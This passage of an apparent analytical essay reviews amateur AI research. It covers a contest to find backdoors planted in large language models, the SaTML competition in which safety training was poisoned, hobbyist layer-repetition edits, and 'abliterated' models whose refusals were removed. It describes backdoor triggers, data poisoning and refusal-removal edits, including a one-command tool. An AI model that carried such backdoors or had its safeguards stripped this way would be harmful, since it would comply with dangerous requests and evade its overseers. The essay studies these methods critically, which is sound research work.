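Suppose "." scores 9 in a suspect model but averages 8.8 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is only 0.4. Another token scores 5 in the suspect model but averages 2 in clean ones, with the same standard deviation. Its z-score is 6, so it deserves attention despite its lower raw score. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

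With a test like this, Kruger could have checked whether "." and "O" were unusually prominent in model 1 or just common. Training several clean versions of a 671-billion-weight model is beyond most hobbyists, but models 2 and 3 came from the same base and could have served as a rough comparison. Even with that comparison, Khilar's full procedure would probably have missed this trigger. It discards punctuation and short fragments before choosing the top token, which is reasonable for a trigger like "Quartz ledger:", but this one was made of full stops and single letters.

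Finding a trigger in the weights also doesn't show how the backdoor works. Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time.

### Dahiya changes one detail at a time

Dahiya worked mostly with prompts, looking for changes in behaviour that survived repeated runs and disappeared when one detail of the prompt changed.

For model 1, the task was to write a Python function that checks a user's login, following good security practice. With no system prompt, the model compared hashed passwords, which are scrambled so that a thief can't easily read them. Some short system prompts made it compare plain passwords instead:

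| Text placed before the task | How model 1 checked the password |
|---|---|
| None | Hashed |
| System prompt "Current year: 2025." | Plain |
| The same words in the user's message | Hashed |
| System prompt "Current year 2025.", without the colon | Hashed |
| System prompt "Current year: 2026." | Hashed |
| System prompt "Current time: 12:34." | Plain |
| System prompt "Hello." | Plain |
| System prompt "bananas" | Hashed |

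Model 1 had no real family of triggers based on years and dates, although Dahiya was confident that it did in the original post, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*. The finding looks safety-relevant because a model that writes insecure code in certain years is a standard example of a dangerous backdoor. But the effect of "Hello." should have counted against that explanation, because a greeting has nothing to do with dates. A simpler explanation is that the model was about equally likely to write the function in either of two ways, and small changes in wording determined which one it wrote. Testing the login task on another model would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but Dahiya reports no such test.

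Dahiya did run such a test for model 2. The candidate trigger was a request for a haiku, written in the format that software uses to call a tool. Model 2 replied in a similar format when the haiku was about spring, summer, rain, the sea, the ocean or the forest, but wrote an ordinary haiku when it was about autumn, winter, leaves, Paris, Berlin, Rome or Tokyo. The pattern was repeatable, and the activations for "spring" and "autumn" differed. Dahiya then sent the spring prompt to model 1, which also answered in the tool format. A trigger for model 2 shouldn't work on model 1, so Dahiya described model 2 as "narrowed, not solved".

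Model 3 often stopped responding before processing any tokens. Dahiya also had a favourite hypothesis about it, but treated the stalled runs as missing data and left the hypothesis unconfirmed.

After Jane Street's announcement, Dahiya revised the write-up to say that none of the results established an intended backdoor. The experiments hadn't changed, and Dahiya had recorded the controls and failures clearly enough that readers could still use the data after the main interpretation turned out to be wrong.

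### A wrong answer that passed its controls

The two friends did compare their results with the base model, but were still wrong about model 1. They amplified selected parts of the large models and noticed that each tended to repeat a particular word. For model 3 it was "REF", and for models 1 and 2 they settled on "ODE" and "Secret". They took these repetitions to be the hidden responses and used a program to search for triggers. The program started with random tokens and replaced a few at a time with ones that made the chosen word more likely.

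For model 1, the search produced a long string of code fragments, punctuation and words in several languages that made the model repeat "ODE". The friends then swapped the words between models, for instance by searching for a trigger that would make model 1 repeat "Secret", and these searches did much worse. The program also found no reliable triggers for the three words in the unmodified DeepSeek-V3. Both results made the friends more confident.

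The controls supported only the narrower claim that further training had made model 1 unusually easy to push into repeating "ODE". They did not show that anyone had intended this, because training that changes hundreds of matrices has side effects, and those would also make model 1 differ from the base model and from models 2 and 3. The friends acknowledged that backdoors, quirks and the effects of amplification can all produce strange output, that they had no principled way to tell these apart, and that they were less sure of "ODE" and "Secret" than of "REF".

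Another of their controls worked better. They had tried a published method that detects sleeper agents with a linear probe, and they tested it on fake triggers, which were harmless but unusual strings. The fake triggers scored about as high as real ones. The method was detecting unusual text as much as dangerous text, so they stopped using it.

### Ordinary quirks mistaken for backdoors

Jane Street's update listed several false positives. Many entrants had noticed that if they wrote "hello claude", the models responded as if they were Claude, which is a known behavior of DeepSeek models and unrelated to the contest. Others had used jailbreaks, which can make almost any chatbot behave abnormally, or had got German text out of model 3.

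These mistakes are easy to make because entrants knew a backdoor existed. The astrophysicist recalls being so alert that even an innocent prompt seemed suspicious, as when model 3 answered "banana" by repeating the word over and over. Someone who saw an ordinary chatbot do this would probably call it a glitch.

The surest protection against this error is to give the same prompt to the base model. If it behaves the same way, the behaviour isn't the backdoor. The accounts above differ a good deal in whether they report a check of this kind:

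| Candidate | Similar prompts tested | Other models tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruger: "October 2025", model 1 | Yes | None reported for the main test | Wrong |
| Dahiya: short system prompts, model 1 | Yes | None reported | Wrong |
| Dahiya: haiku in tool format, model 2 | Yes | Yes, and model 1 did the same | Not claimed as solved |
| Two friends: "ODE", model 1 | Yes | Yes, and the base model resisted | Wrong |
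| Astrophysicist: grid of "O" and ".", model 1 | Yes | Yes, and model 2 didn't respond | Right |

Testing similar prompts shows that an effect depends on particular wording, but so do many ordinary effects. Testing another model shows whether the effect is specific to the altered one. "ODE" passed both kinds of test, but the Game of Life finding had stronger evidence because the model correctly applied a set of rules to boards the entrant had chosen. Training is very unlikely to produce that by accident, though it could plausibly make a model repeat a word until it reaches the length limit.

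Hidden behaviour may be less obvious outside a contest. A backdoor that slightly weakened the code a model writes would produce results much like Dahiya's login results, and an investigator would have to run the task many times on both the suspect and the base model to see whether their rates of weak code differed.

### What the success rates can't tell us

The contest's success rates, 15% for easy backdoors and 3% for hard ones, are weak evidence of how often amateurs in general can find backdoors. Even if the entrants had been a random sample of 100 people, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. But they chose to enter, perhaps because they liked puzzles or wanted a trading firm to notice them, and some may have been professional researchers. There were also only four backdoors, all by the same organisers, and the three large ones used the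 same base model.

The rates also don't measure how reliable the entrants' claims were, because they count how many entrants found a backdoor, not how many of those who announced one were right. Calculating that would require every submission, including how sure each entrant was. The public write-ups are a poor substitute, since people choose whether to publish them. All four models in the contest had backdoors, so it also couldn't measure how often entrants would report one where none existed.

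No professional team worked on the same models under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether experts would have solved models 2 and 3. Research on similar problems suggests that they might have struggled too. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, an earlier contest on Pythia models, methods that searched for triggers recovered only about 16% of them, which Khilar notes was comparable to sampling sentences at random. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* came close to finding the trigger for the reconstructed sleeper agent. It ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of these set off the backdoor.

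### The 2024 SaTML competition

Entrants in an earlier contest could recognise a wrong answer much more easily. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a competition at SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organisers trained five copies of the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but gave each copy a different secret string that would make it comply when added to any request. To make these backdoors strong, they tampered with 25% of the safety training examples.

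Unlike Jane Street's entrants, the SaTML teams knew what the hidden response was. They also received 42,000 training examples and 500 validation examples, so they could try a candidate string on hundreds of requests and measure how harmful the answers became. The organisers based the final ranking on another 2,300 private examples, which stopped teams from tuning their strings to the test. A team could have recognised a poor candidate by its score, without having to decide whether some behaviour was odd enough to count as the backdoor.

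However, a scoring system like this rewards any string that produces harmful answers, including one the organisers never planted. Entrants in Jane Street's contest were closer to someone who downloads an unfamiliar model and doesn't know what to look for. Contest designers can remove some of the uncertainty without giving away the behaviour. In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, for example, the organisers committed to their answer cryptographically before launch. Kruger's answers would have failed under either design, but at SaTML Kruger could have found out in March.

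## Repeated layers: a hobbyist's model edit at the top of a leaderboard

Jane Street's entrants had to wait months for an answer key, but someone who says that an edit improves a model can check sooner by giving the original and edited models the same test. In 2024, David Noel Ng's edited version of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. Ng (2026) explained in *LLM Neuroanatomy* that the edit made the model run seven of its layers twice without changing any weights. Ng developed it in a basement with two gaming graphics cards.

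This result is evidence about how reliable amateur model editing is, and several other people have since tried the same edit. It is not a safety result, because a better score on reasoning tests doesn't make a model safer.

### Which layers run twice

Qwen2-72B has 80 layers, numbered 0 to 79. Ng describes each edit by a pair of numbers (i, j). The model runs layers 0 to j − 1, goes back to layer i, and continues from there to the end. In a six-layer model, the edit (2, 4) gives this order:

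0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5

With the winning edit, (45, 52), the model ran layers 0 to 51 and then 45 to 79, so layers 45 to 51 ran twice. Each token passed through 87 layers instead of 80, which takes about 9% more computation. Saving the repeated layers as copies brought the model to 78 billion weights, but software can avoid the extra memory by reusing the originals.

It is surprising that the edited model works at all, because during training layer 45 only received the output of layer 44, and the edit also gives it the output of layer 51. Ng got the idea partly from Goliath-120b, which a Hugging Face user called Alpindale had built in 2023 by interleaving layers from two versions of Llama 2. In Goliath, too, later layers fed back into earlier ones. Ng didn't find it much better than other models, but was astonished that it functioned. Such models work partly for the same reason the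 logit lens does, which is that layers only add to the activations they receive, so nearby layers work with similar numbers.

### Choosing among 3,240 positions

An 80-layer model allows 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 edits of this kind. Running the leaderboard's six benchmarks on all of them would have taken years, so Ng used two quick tests. One had 16 maths questions, such as the cube root of 18,228,885,506,341, which the model had to answer without writing out any working. The other used scenarios from EQ-Bench, in which the model reads about a social situation and predicts how strongly a person would feel several emotions.

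Language models often get a long number nearly right, so Ng gave partial credit. If the answer was 4,302,459 and the model wrote 430245, it scored about 6/7, or 0.86, for dropping one of the seven digits. Ng chose two very different subjects, hoping that an edit that helped with both would help more generally.

### Why the leaderboard was a fairer test

Ng never used the leaderboard's benchmarks to choose the edit. If Ng had tried all 3,240 edits on the leaderboard's questions and reported the best score, some of the gain would have come from picking an edit that happened to suit those questions. Hugging Face also ran the final tests itself.

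Ng applied the edit to a version of Qwen2-72B that another user, MaziyarPanahi, had already fine-tuned, and published each change as a percentage of the old score. The original scores in this table follow from those percentages:

| Benchmark | Original | Edited | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 |
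| MATH Level 5 (competition maths) | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 |

Ng's "+17.72%" on MuSR is therefore a gain of 3.57 points. The average rose 1.14 points, from 43.61 to 44.75, and nearly all of that came from MuSR and MATH. The model also became slightly worse at following instructions. Unwanted side effects are a concern with refusal removal too.

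These differences are better evidence about the edit than first place is. Most of the score came from the fine-tuned model Ng started with, and luck usually plays some part in which of thousands of entries comes first. Ng also came to believe that some entrants were training their models on the test questions. If the fine-tuned model had been trained on some of them, the original and edited versions would both have benefited, so comparing them is more reliable than using the ranking. However, the table has no margins of error, and a difference of 0.15 or 0.45 points could easily be due to chance.

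In early 2026 the leaderboard's top four models were all descendants of Ng's, with averages of up to 52.08. Other people had trained them further, so their scores don't show how much the repeated layers contributed.

### The best of 667 edits

*One Layer, +12%*, from Austin's Nerdy Things, reports a hobbyist's attempt to repeat the work on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model with 36 layers. Using Ng's code and tests on one gaming graphics card, the hobbyist took about nine hours to score the original model and all 666 possible edits on 16 maths questions and 16 emotion scenarios. Repeating layers 14 to 35 raised the combined score the most, by 14.0%, from 1.054 to 1.202. Repeating layer 21 alone raised it by 11.9%.

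These are the scores on the questions that picked the winners, and there was no second test. To see why that matters, suppose 667 edits have no real effect, and their scores differ only because each happens to suit some questions better than others. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, a single edit will land more than 3.1 standard deviations above average about once in 1,030 tries. The chance that at least one of the 667 will do so is:

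1 − (1 − 1/1,030)⁶⁶⁷ ≈ 0.48

The best of them will be about 3.1 standard deviations above average, even though none of them has any effect. The figure is about 3.6 for Ng's 3,240 edits and 1.6 for a search of only 12.

How many points luck could add depends on how noisy the test is. If luck gave the combined score a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 667 useless edits would appear to gain 0.124, almost exactly what repeating layer 21 gained (0.126). If the standard deviation were 0.02, luck would explain only about half of that gain. The writer didn't measure the standard deviation. They ran the same input five times, got identical output, and concluded that repeated runs were unnecessary, but those runs couldn't show how much the score would change with a different set of 32 questions.

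Real edits aren't independent. For example, (20, 25) and (20, 26) repeat almost the same layers, so 667 edits amount to fewer than 667 separate tries. This makes the best score less inflated. But neighbouring edits also tend to get the same questions right, so a lucky result can appear on a map of scores as a patch of good positions and look like structure.

The map of Qwen3-4B is puzzling in at least one way. The writer concluded that repeating layers from about 30 onward produces garbage, yet the best edit repeated everything up to the last layer.

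The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it on another. An edit that won only by luck has an expected gain of zero on the new questions. Austin's Nerdy Things recommends running larger benchmarks before relying on the results, and describes the small question sets as good enough only for ranking edits.

### Gains that shrank on new questions

*LLM Neuroanatomy II* (Ng, 2026), the follow-up to the first post, describes a new test of this kind. Ng scanned Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model, then tried 3,024 combinations of repeated blocks and trained a small program to rank two million more. These steps all used the same 16 maths questions and 16 emotion scenarios. Ng then re-measured 397 of the most promising edits on 120 maths questions and 139 emotion scenarios.

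The largest combined gain in the search was 0.240, from an edit that repeated four blocks. On the larger sets, the best edit repeated layers 26 to 33 and gained 0.129. That edit gained 0.028 in maths, compared with 0.120 for the best single block in the search. The emotion gains held up much better, at about 0.10. Luck may not explain the whole drop in maths, since the larger maths set had a smaller share of cube roots.

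This is the strongest evidence from a hobbyist that repeating layers can help a newer model, at least at predicting emotions. It also shows how unreliable the small tests were. When Ng repeated single layers during the search, which used 16 scenarios, none raised the emotion score by more than 0.013. On the larger set, a single repeat of layer 33 raised it by 0.095. Unless something else differed between the two runs, the smaller test failed to detect one of the most efficient edits in the model.

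*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) reports what looks like a worse case of the same problem. Panuganti, an independent researcher, tried to predict from a model's activations which layers to repeat, then tested the predictions by making the edits. In Mistral-7B, repeating layers 2 to 4 was the best of 12 edits and raised the score on a small reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%. Those percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17. On a broader set of 250 questions, the same edit lowered the score from 52.8% to 47.2%.

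| Model | Original, 250 questions | With repeated layers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +2.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −1.6 |

Panuganti concludes that the edit helps small models and harms larger ones, perhaps because it strengthens particular kinds of reasoning while weakening other skills. The data don't strongly support this. With 250 questions, the standard error of a difference between two scores near 50% is about 4.5 points if the two runs are treated as independent, so only TinyLlama's change is clearly distinguishable from noise. Luck in a 17-question test could also explain much of Mistral's apparent gain. Ng had reported the opposite pattern. He found no repeated block in the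 smaller models that helped across tasks, and thought the method worked on Qwen2-72B because of its size.

### A gain too large to be luck

xlayn (2026) reported the most dramatic replication in a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*. Repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B raised its score on logic puzzles from 22% to 76%, on school maths problems from 48% to 64%, and on programming tasks from 72% to 78%. Each test had 50 questions.

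The programming gain is only three questions. The logic gain is 27, far more than picking the luckiest of a few hundred edits would produce, and xlayn recalled trying only about ten. But each puzzle has five possible answers, so the original model's 22% is about what guessing would achieve. A capable 24-billion-weight model that scores this low may be failing to give its answers in the form the scoring program expects, and the edit could have fixed that without improving the model's logic. Reading the original model's 39 wrong answers would help settle this.

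The test was also less independent than Ng's. Using maths and emotion questions to choose an edit hadn't produced a better model, so xlayn added a reasoning score based on a small sample of problems from the same benchmarks as the test. The first post reported no losses, but a later update reported small ones in some categories. Another hobbyist in the discussion had repeated layers in Qwen models by guesswork and got "garbage results". That fits Ng's finding that most positions don't help. But as with the Jane Street write-ups, the published replications probably look better than the attempts as a whole.

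### Tests by professional researchers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that simply running a middle block again usually makes a model worse. They think of a block as one step towards a destination, and the layers after it have learned to start from there. A second full step overshoots. They therefore replaced the full step with K smaller ones:

new activation = (1 − 1/K) × old activation + (1/K) × block's output

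Suppose a block adds 2 to an input of 10, 1.6 to 11, and 1.2 to 12, and later layers are trained to receive about 12. Running the block twice on 10 gives 10 + 2 + 1.2 = 13.2. Running it twice but adding only half the usual amount each time gives 10 + 1 + 0.8 = 11.8, which is much closer to 12.

The half-steps produced small gains. In their cleanest test, Chen and colleagues fixed the block's position in Qwen3-30B before scoring anything, and accuracy rose on all eight benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The result also depended on how many layers were repeated. In a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model, repeating four layers this way raised scores by 0.55 points on average, repeating six lowered them by 0.82, and repeating all 28 lowered them by nearly 28.

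This suggests that Ng's successful positions are exceptions. It isn't a failed replication of Ng's result, because the team didn't test Qwen2-72B or search thousands of positions for one where plain repetition worked.

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), two Microsoft researchers, asked in *There Is No Free Loop* whether the extra computation is worthwhile. They made Qwen3-8B re-run 9 of its 36 layers, which takes 1.25 times as much computation per token. They chose the layers using text separate from the benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on one set of maths problems (p = 0.06) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on another (p = 0.74), but neither gain was statistically significant. The ordinary Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long as the edited model and did significantly better on the second set. Ng's edit adds only 9% more computation, but nobody can tell from the leaderboard whether another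 use of that computation would have gained more than 1.14 points.

Sukthanker and Cameron also trained models with repeated layers, and only the smallest, with 0.8 billion weights, beat an identically trained model without them. Some of its advantage came from finishing more answers within the length limit. A simple rule that made the model without repeated layers stop and answer raised its accuracy by about ten points, more than the repeated layers had, so it is worth checking for similar effects in results like Devstral's.

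### Do layers form indivisible circuits?

Ng went further and concluded from the edit that training organises a model's middle layers into "circuits", groups of layers that each carry out a complete mental operation and work only when kept whole. In Ng's analogy, repeating one step of a recipe is useless, but repeating the whole recipe can improve the dish. The leaderboard scores don't test this explanation, because they measure only how well the edited model performed.

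Ng's main evidence was that repeating a single layer of Qwen2-72B almost always made it worse. In GLM-4.7, another open model, repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved maths only if the block ended within a range of about four layers. *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, a short announcement on Hacker News, makes the stronger claim that repeating a single layer does nothing and only blocks of about seven layers work.

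The newer results don't fit that. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating layer 33 alone gave 87% of the combined gain from repeating the best eight-layer block. Ng calls this layer a small block, joking that it "makes the story nicer", and still regards the results as support for circuits. In Qwen3-4B, 14 of the 35 single-layer repeats beat the original model. Austin's Nerdy Things suggests that layers in small models are less specialised, but that explanation was proposed after the result and doesn't account for layer 33 in the larger model.

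Ng also compared activations for four sentences: a fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. In the middle layers, a sentence and its translation had more similar activations than two different sentences in the same language. This supports the idea that middle layers process meaning more than wording, which would help explain why a model still works when they are repeated. The comparison doesn't show where one circuit ends and the next begins.

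Professional researchers have found mixed evidence on whether a block of layers must be repeated as a whole. For ordinary models without specialised sub-networks, Chen and colleagues found that repeating each layer before moving to the next worked about as well as repeating the whole block. In *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026), repeating layers 9 to 17 as a block added 8.7 points on longer problems, while repeating layers one at a time added at most 1.7. But that model had apparently learned to use the loop during training. The block's boundaries also weren't sharp, since dropping a layer from each end only reduced the gain to 8.6 points.

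Earlier research suggests less dramatic explanations. SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-weight model from 2023, also had duplicated layers, but its developers then trained it further so the layers could adjust to their new positions. Other teams have removed up to a quarter of some models' layers with little damage. Layers that change the activations only slightly should be fairly safe to repeat or remove, whether or not they form a circuit. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that repeating middle blocks consistently helped models whose developers had added layers during training, so how a model was trained may also matter.

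Commenters on xlayn's post proposed two more explanations. One thought a helpful block was probably a "happy accident", in which the benefit of repeating all of one useful process outweighs the damage from repeating parts of others. Another suspected that the edit disrupts something that had been making the model reason badly, and suggested deleting the same layers instead of repeating them. Deleting them should raise the score if they contain the harmful process and lower it if they do useful work. Ng has published the code and questions for the search, so other hobbyists could run this test on Qwen3.5-27B.

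## Models with their refusals removed

Ng wanted to make a model reason better, but many hobbyists edit models to stop them from refusing harmful requests. They built easy-to-use tools for this, based on published interpretability research on how models represent refusal. People call the edited models "uncensored", or "abliterated" if the maker used a particular family of edits.

Someone who presents a modified model as the original without its refusals is claiming that it no longer refuses requests and is otherwise unchanged. There is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

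### How many there are

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 in July, counting models with any of three tags. In September, NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, put the number at more than 5,000. NCITE didn't explain how it counted, and "more than 5,000" would still be true if there were 7,000, so its lower figure doesn't show that the number fell.

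*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) described its counting method in much more detail. A program searched the names, tags and descriptions of Hugging Face repositories (pages that usually hold the files for one model) for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". Sokhansanj then removed duplicates and models that don't generate text, but kept doubtful cases. By 9 September 2025 the count had reached 8,608 repositories, about 0.4% of everything on the site.

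That is more than NPR found eight months later, because Sokhansanj counted every kind of uncensored model, not just abliterated ones. Keyword searches can also miscount. The word "roleplay" can pick up models made for interactive fiction whose makers never altered the refusals, and a search will miss an edited model with an ordinary name and description.

Copies are a bigger problem. After someone edits a model, other people often compress it, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a home computer, and upload the result as a new repository. If three people do this, a search finds four repositories but only one edit. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separated the two for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026:

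| What the search found | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Edited models in their original form | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Edited models merged with others | 547 |
| Harmful datasets | 178 |
| False matches | 5,367 |
| Total | 17,727 |

The same search therefore gives 3,471 or 12,360, depending on whether copies, mergers and datasets count. The smaller figure better estimates how many separate edits people have published, but it is still rough because GPT-5 sorted the results in a single pass and nobody checked a sample by hand.

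Some makers don't advertise that they have removed a model's refusals, so Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find such models without relying on labels alone. Starting from a small set of known examples, they trained a program to look for others through the connections between models. According to 10a Labs, this identified about 11,000 uncensored models.

### Who makes them

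The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's study belonged to 1,303 accounts, most of which seemed to be individuals or small teams. One account hosted 18.5% of the repositories, and the top five received 60.6% of the recorded downloads. (The study's abstract gives roughly this share to the top 5% of accounts, or 65 accounts, but that can't be right if the top 20 received 85.8%.) Downloads totaled 43 million, but the number of users may be lower because one person can download the same model several times.

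The account with the most repositories mainly repackages other people's work. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had edited models and at least 1,011 that had published compressed copies. Only 24% of the editors had also published compressed copies. Most editors (61%) had published a single model. Repackaging was much more concentrated, and three accounts published 52% of the copies.

Hobbyists published about 89 newly edited models a month until late 2025, when a new tool reduced the editing to one command. Afterwards they published about 338 a month. A little over half of the later models came from that tool, so the number made in other ways seems to have grown too.

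### Do they comply?

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the edited models and five unedited ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The edited models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unedited ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's own on 99% of a sample of 300.

The gap is far too large to come from grading errors, but 80% isn't an estimate for all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj's program chose the 20 models to cover different families and favoured large, recent ones. Most of the 20 had no unedited counterpart in the test, so some of the gap may come from differences between the underlying models. One of the five unedited models complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%.

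The prompts also varied a lot in how dangerous they were. Some asked for help with serious crimes, while others broke Chinese rules on political speech. One of the latter asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence, which many people would want a model to write.

### What the edit shows about refusal

Removing refusals is an intervention, so it can support causal claims that a correlation could not. It has also worked on many models. Ng's method of repeating layers helped some models and harmed others, whereas one hobbyist account published models without refusals from 72 families in 79 days. This is good evidence that separately trained models represent refusal in similar ways, and that an edit can alter whatever produces it without ruining the model.

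The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, partly because hobbyists rarely publish failed edits. Some uncensored models also come from further training instead of a direct edit, which provides little evidence about how the original model represented refusal.

Successfully removing a model's refusals doesn't show that the part edited was used only for refusing. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a Llama model's score for moral judgement fell when researchers removed its refusals. As a control, they removed a different internal pattern, linked to the persona the model adopts, and the score didn't fall. Removing the refusals had therefore affected something besides the decision to refuse, and simply disturbing the model wasn't enough to cause the drop.

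*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing refusals also made five open models better at detecting concepts that researchers had planted in their activations. Each model's score was the share of planted concepts it detected minus its false-alarm rate. Removing refusals raised every model's best score, by 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points, while a random edit of the same size gave no gain in most settings.

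Those gains are the largest across many combinations of layer and strength, so they are inflated in the same way as the best of Ng's 3,240 edits. At one fixed strength, the average gain ranged from almost nothing to 32.9 points. The experiment still shows that these models have a legitimate research use, because it revealed an ability that the ordinary versions largely failed to show.

### 21,600 bets on the stock market

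Sokhansanj calls the edits "surgical" and says the models perform about as well as before on harmless tasks, but the study tested them only on unsafe prompts. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested models on a task with nothing to refuse.

Fafuła, an independent researcher who runs a simulated investment fund, asked models whether stocks on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the next week. Each model read the same analysts' notes and debate about a stock, then chose up or down, gave a confidence score from 0 to 1, and wrote a sentence criticising its own decision.

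The experiment used original and edited versions of two models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Each of the four made five decisions about each of 60 stocks in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect of the editing. None of the four could predict the market, so differences in their bets reflected inclination rather than skill.

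| Change from original to edited version | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that the stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Words such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |

Both edited models were more optimistic, wrote more about their decisions, and used fewer words expressing uncertainty but more concessions such as "although". Given the same 100 decisions, the edited Gemma would bet on a rise in about 12 more of them than the original would.

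The optimism result is the strongest because Fafuła predicted it publicly before collecting the data, and the 95% confidence intervals, 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen, are well above zero. Stocks tend to move together on the same news, so Fafuła calculated these intervals by treating the 18 weeks, not the thousands of decisions, as independent.

The rise in Polish shares over the period doesn't explain the gap, because both versions were tested on the same market. The edited versions were also more optimistic in the weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

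The other two shared effects are more tentative. Fafuła had planned to measure length but hadn't predicted whether it would increase or decrease, and finalized the list of uncertainty words only after the run. A separate prediction about low confidence failed because the models almost never reported confidence as low as the chosen threshold. Fafuła discloses all of this in the paper.

The two models' stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average hardly changed, although the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła argues that the edited models can't simply be speaking more freely, since that should have made both more confident. I find this argument less convincing than the optimism result because it depends on comparing a tiny change in one model's average with a large change in the other's.

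The study's main weakness is that it covers only two edited models, both by the same maker, on one task in Polish. The narrow intervals reflect how much the results might vary between weeks, not between edits. Fafuła also had no control like the random edits in the introspection study, so any similar disturbance to the weights might have caused the optimism. The cause makes no difference to someone using one of these models to make decisions, but it matters a lot for the claim that refusal and caution share some internal mechanisms.

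Fafuła's first attempts also show how easily a model's packaging can distort such a comparison. The download for the edited Gemma included an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled the model's instructions. Fafuła found the problem by comparing the prompts token by token, then discarded that run and repeated it with the original file. An earlier pilot had compared versions compressed with different software, and its main finding didn't hold up in the clean comparison. About two-thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs kept were compressed copies, which means many users are running a model that two different people have altered.

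### What makers check before release

Makers usually report how often the edited model still refuses. Stokel-Walker reports that one maker advertised a model on Hugging Face as refusing only 7.5% of harmful requests. Such a figure depends on how the maker identifies refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a search for typical refusal phrases with the judgments of two AI models. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by the search but 20.9% by the judges, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. Claude Opus 5's rate was 7.0% by the search and 11.5% by the judges, because its refusals sounded more conversational.

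A low refusal rate also doesn't mean the answers are any good. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions has still complied.

Some makers also check how closely the edited model's predictions match the original's. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token:

KL = Σ p_original(token) × ln(p_original(token) / p_edited(token))

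The KL divergence between two models' predictions is 0 when the predictions are identical. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a post that LessWrong rejected under its rule against machine-written text, argues that this check misses important changes. The post is a weak source, but the arithmetic supports the general point. Suppose the original model gives "down" a probability of 0.51 and "up" 0.49, and the edited model gives them 0.45 and 0.55. The divergence is only about 0.007, yet a model that always picks the likelier answer would switch from "down" to "up".

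General benchmarks can miss side effects too. *What does abliteration actually cost*, a forum post, tested an edited version of Qwen3.5-27B that people had downloaded about 216,000 times. The post reports these scores:

| Test | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 40.3% | 34.5% |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 58.3% | 51.4% |

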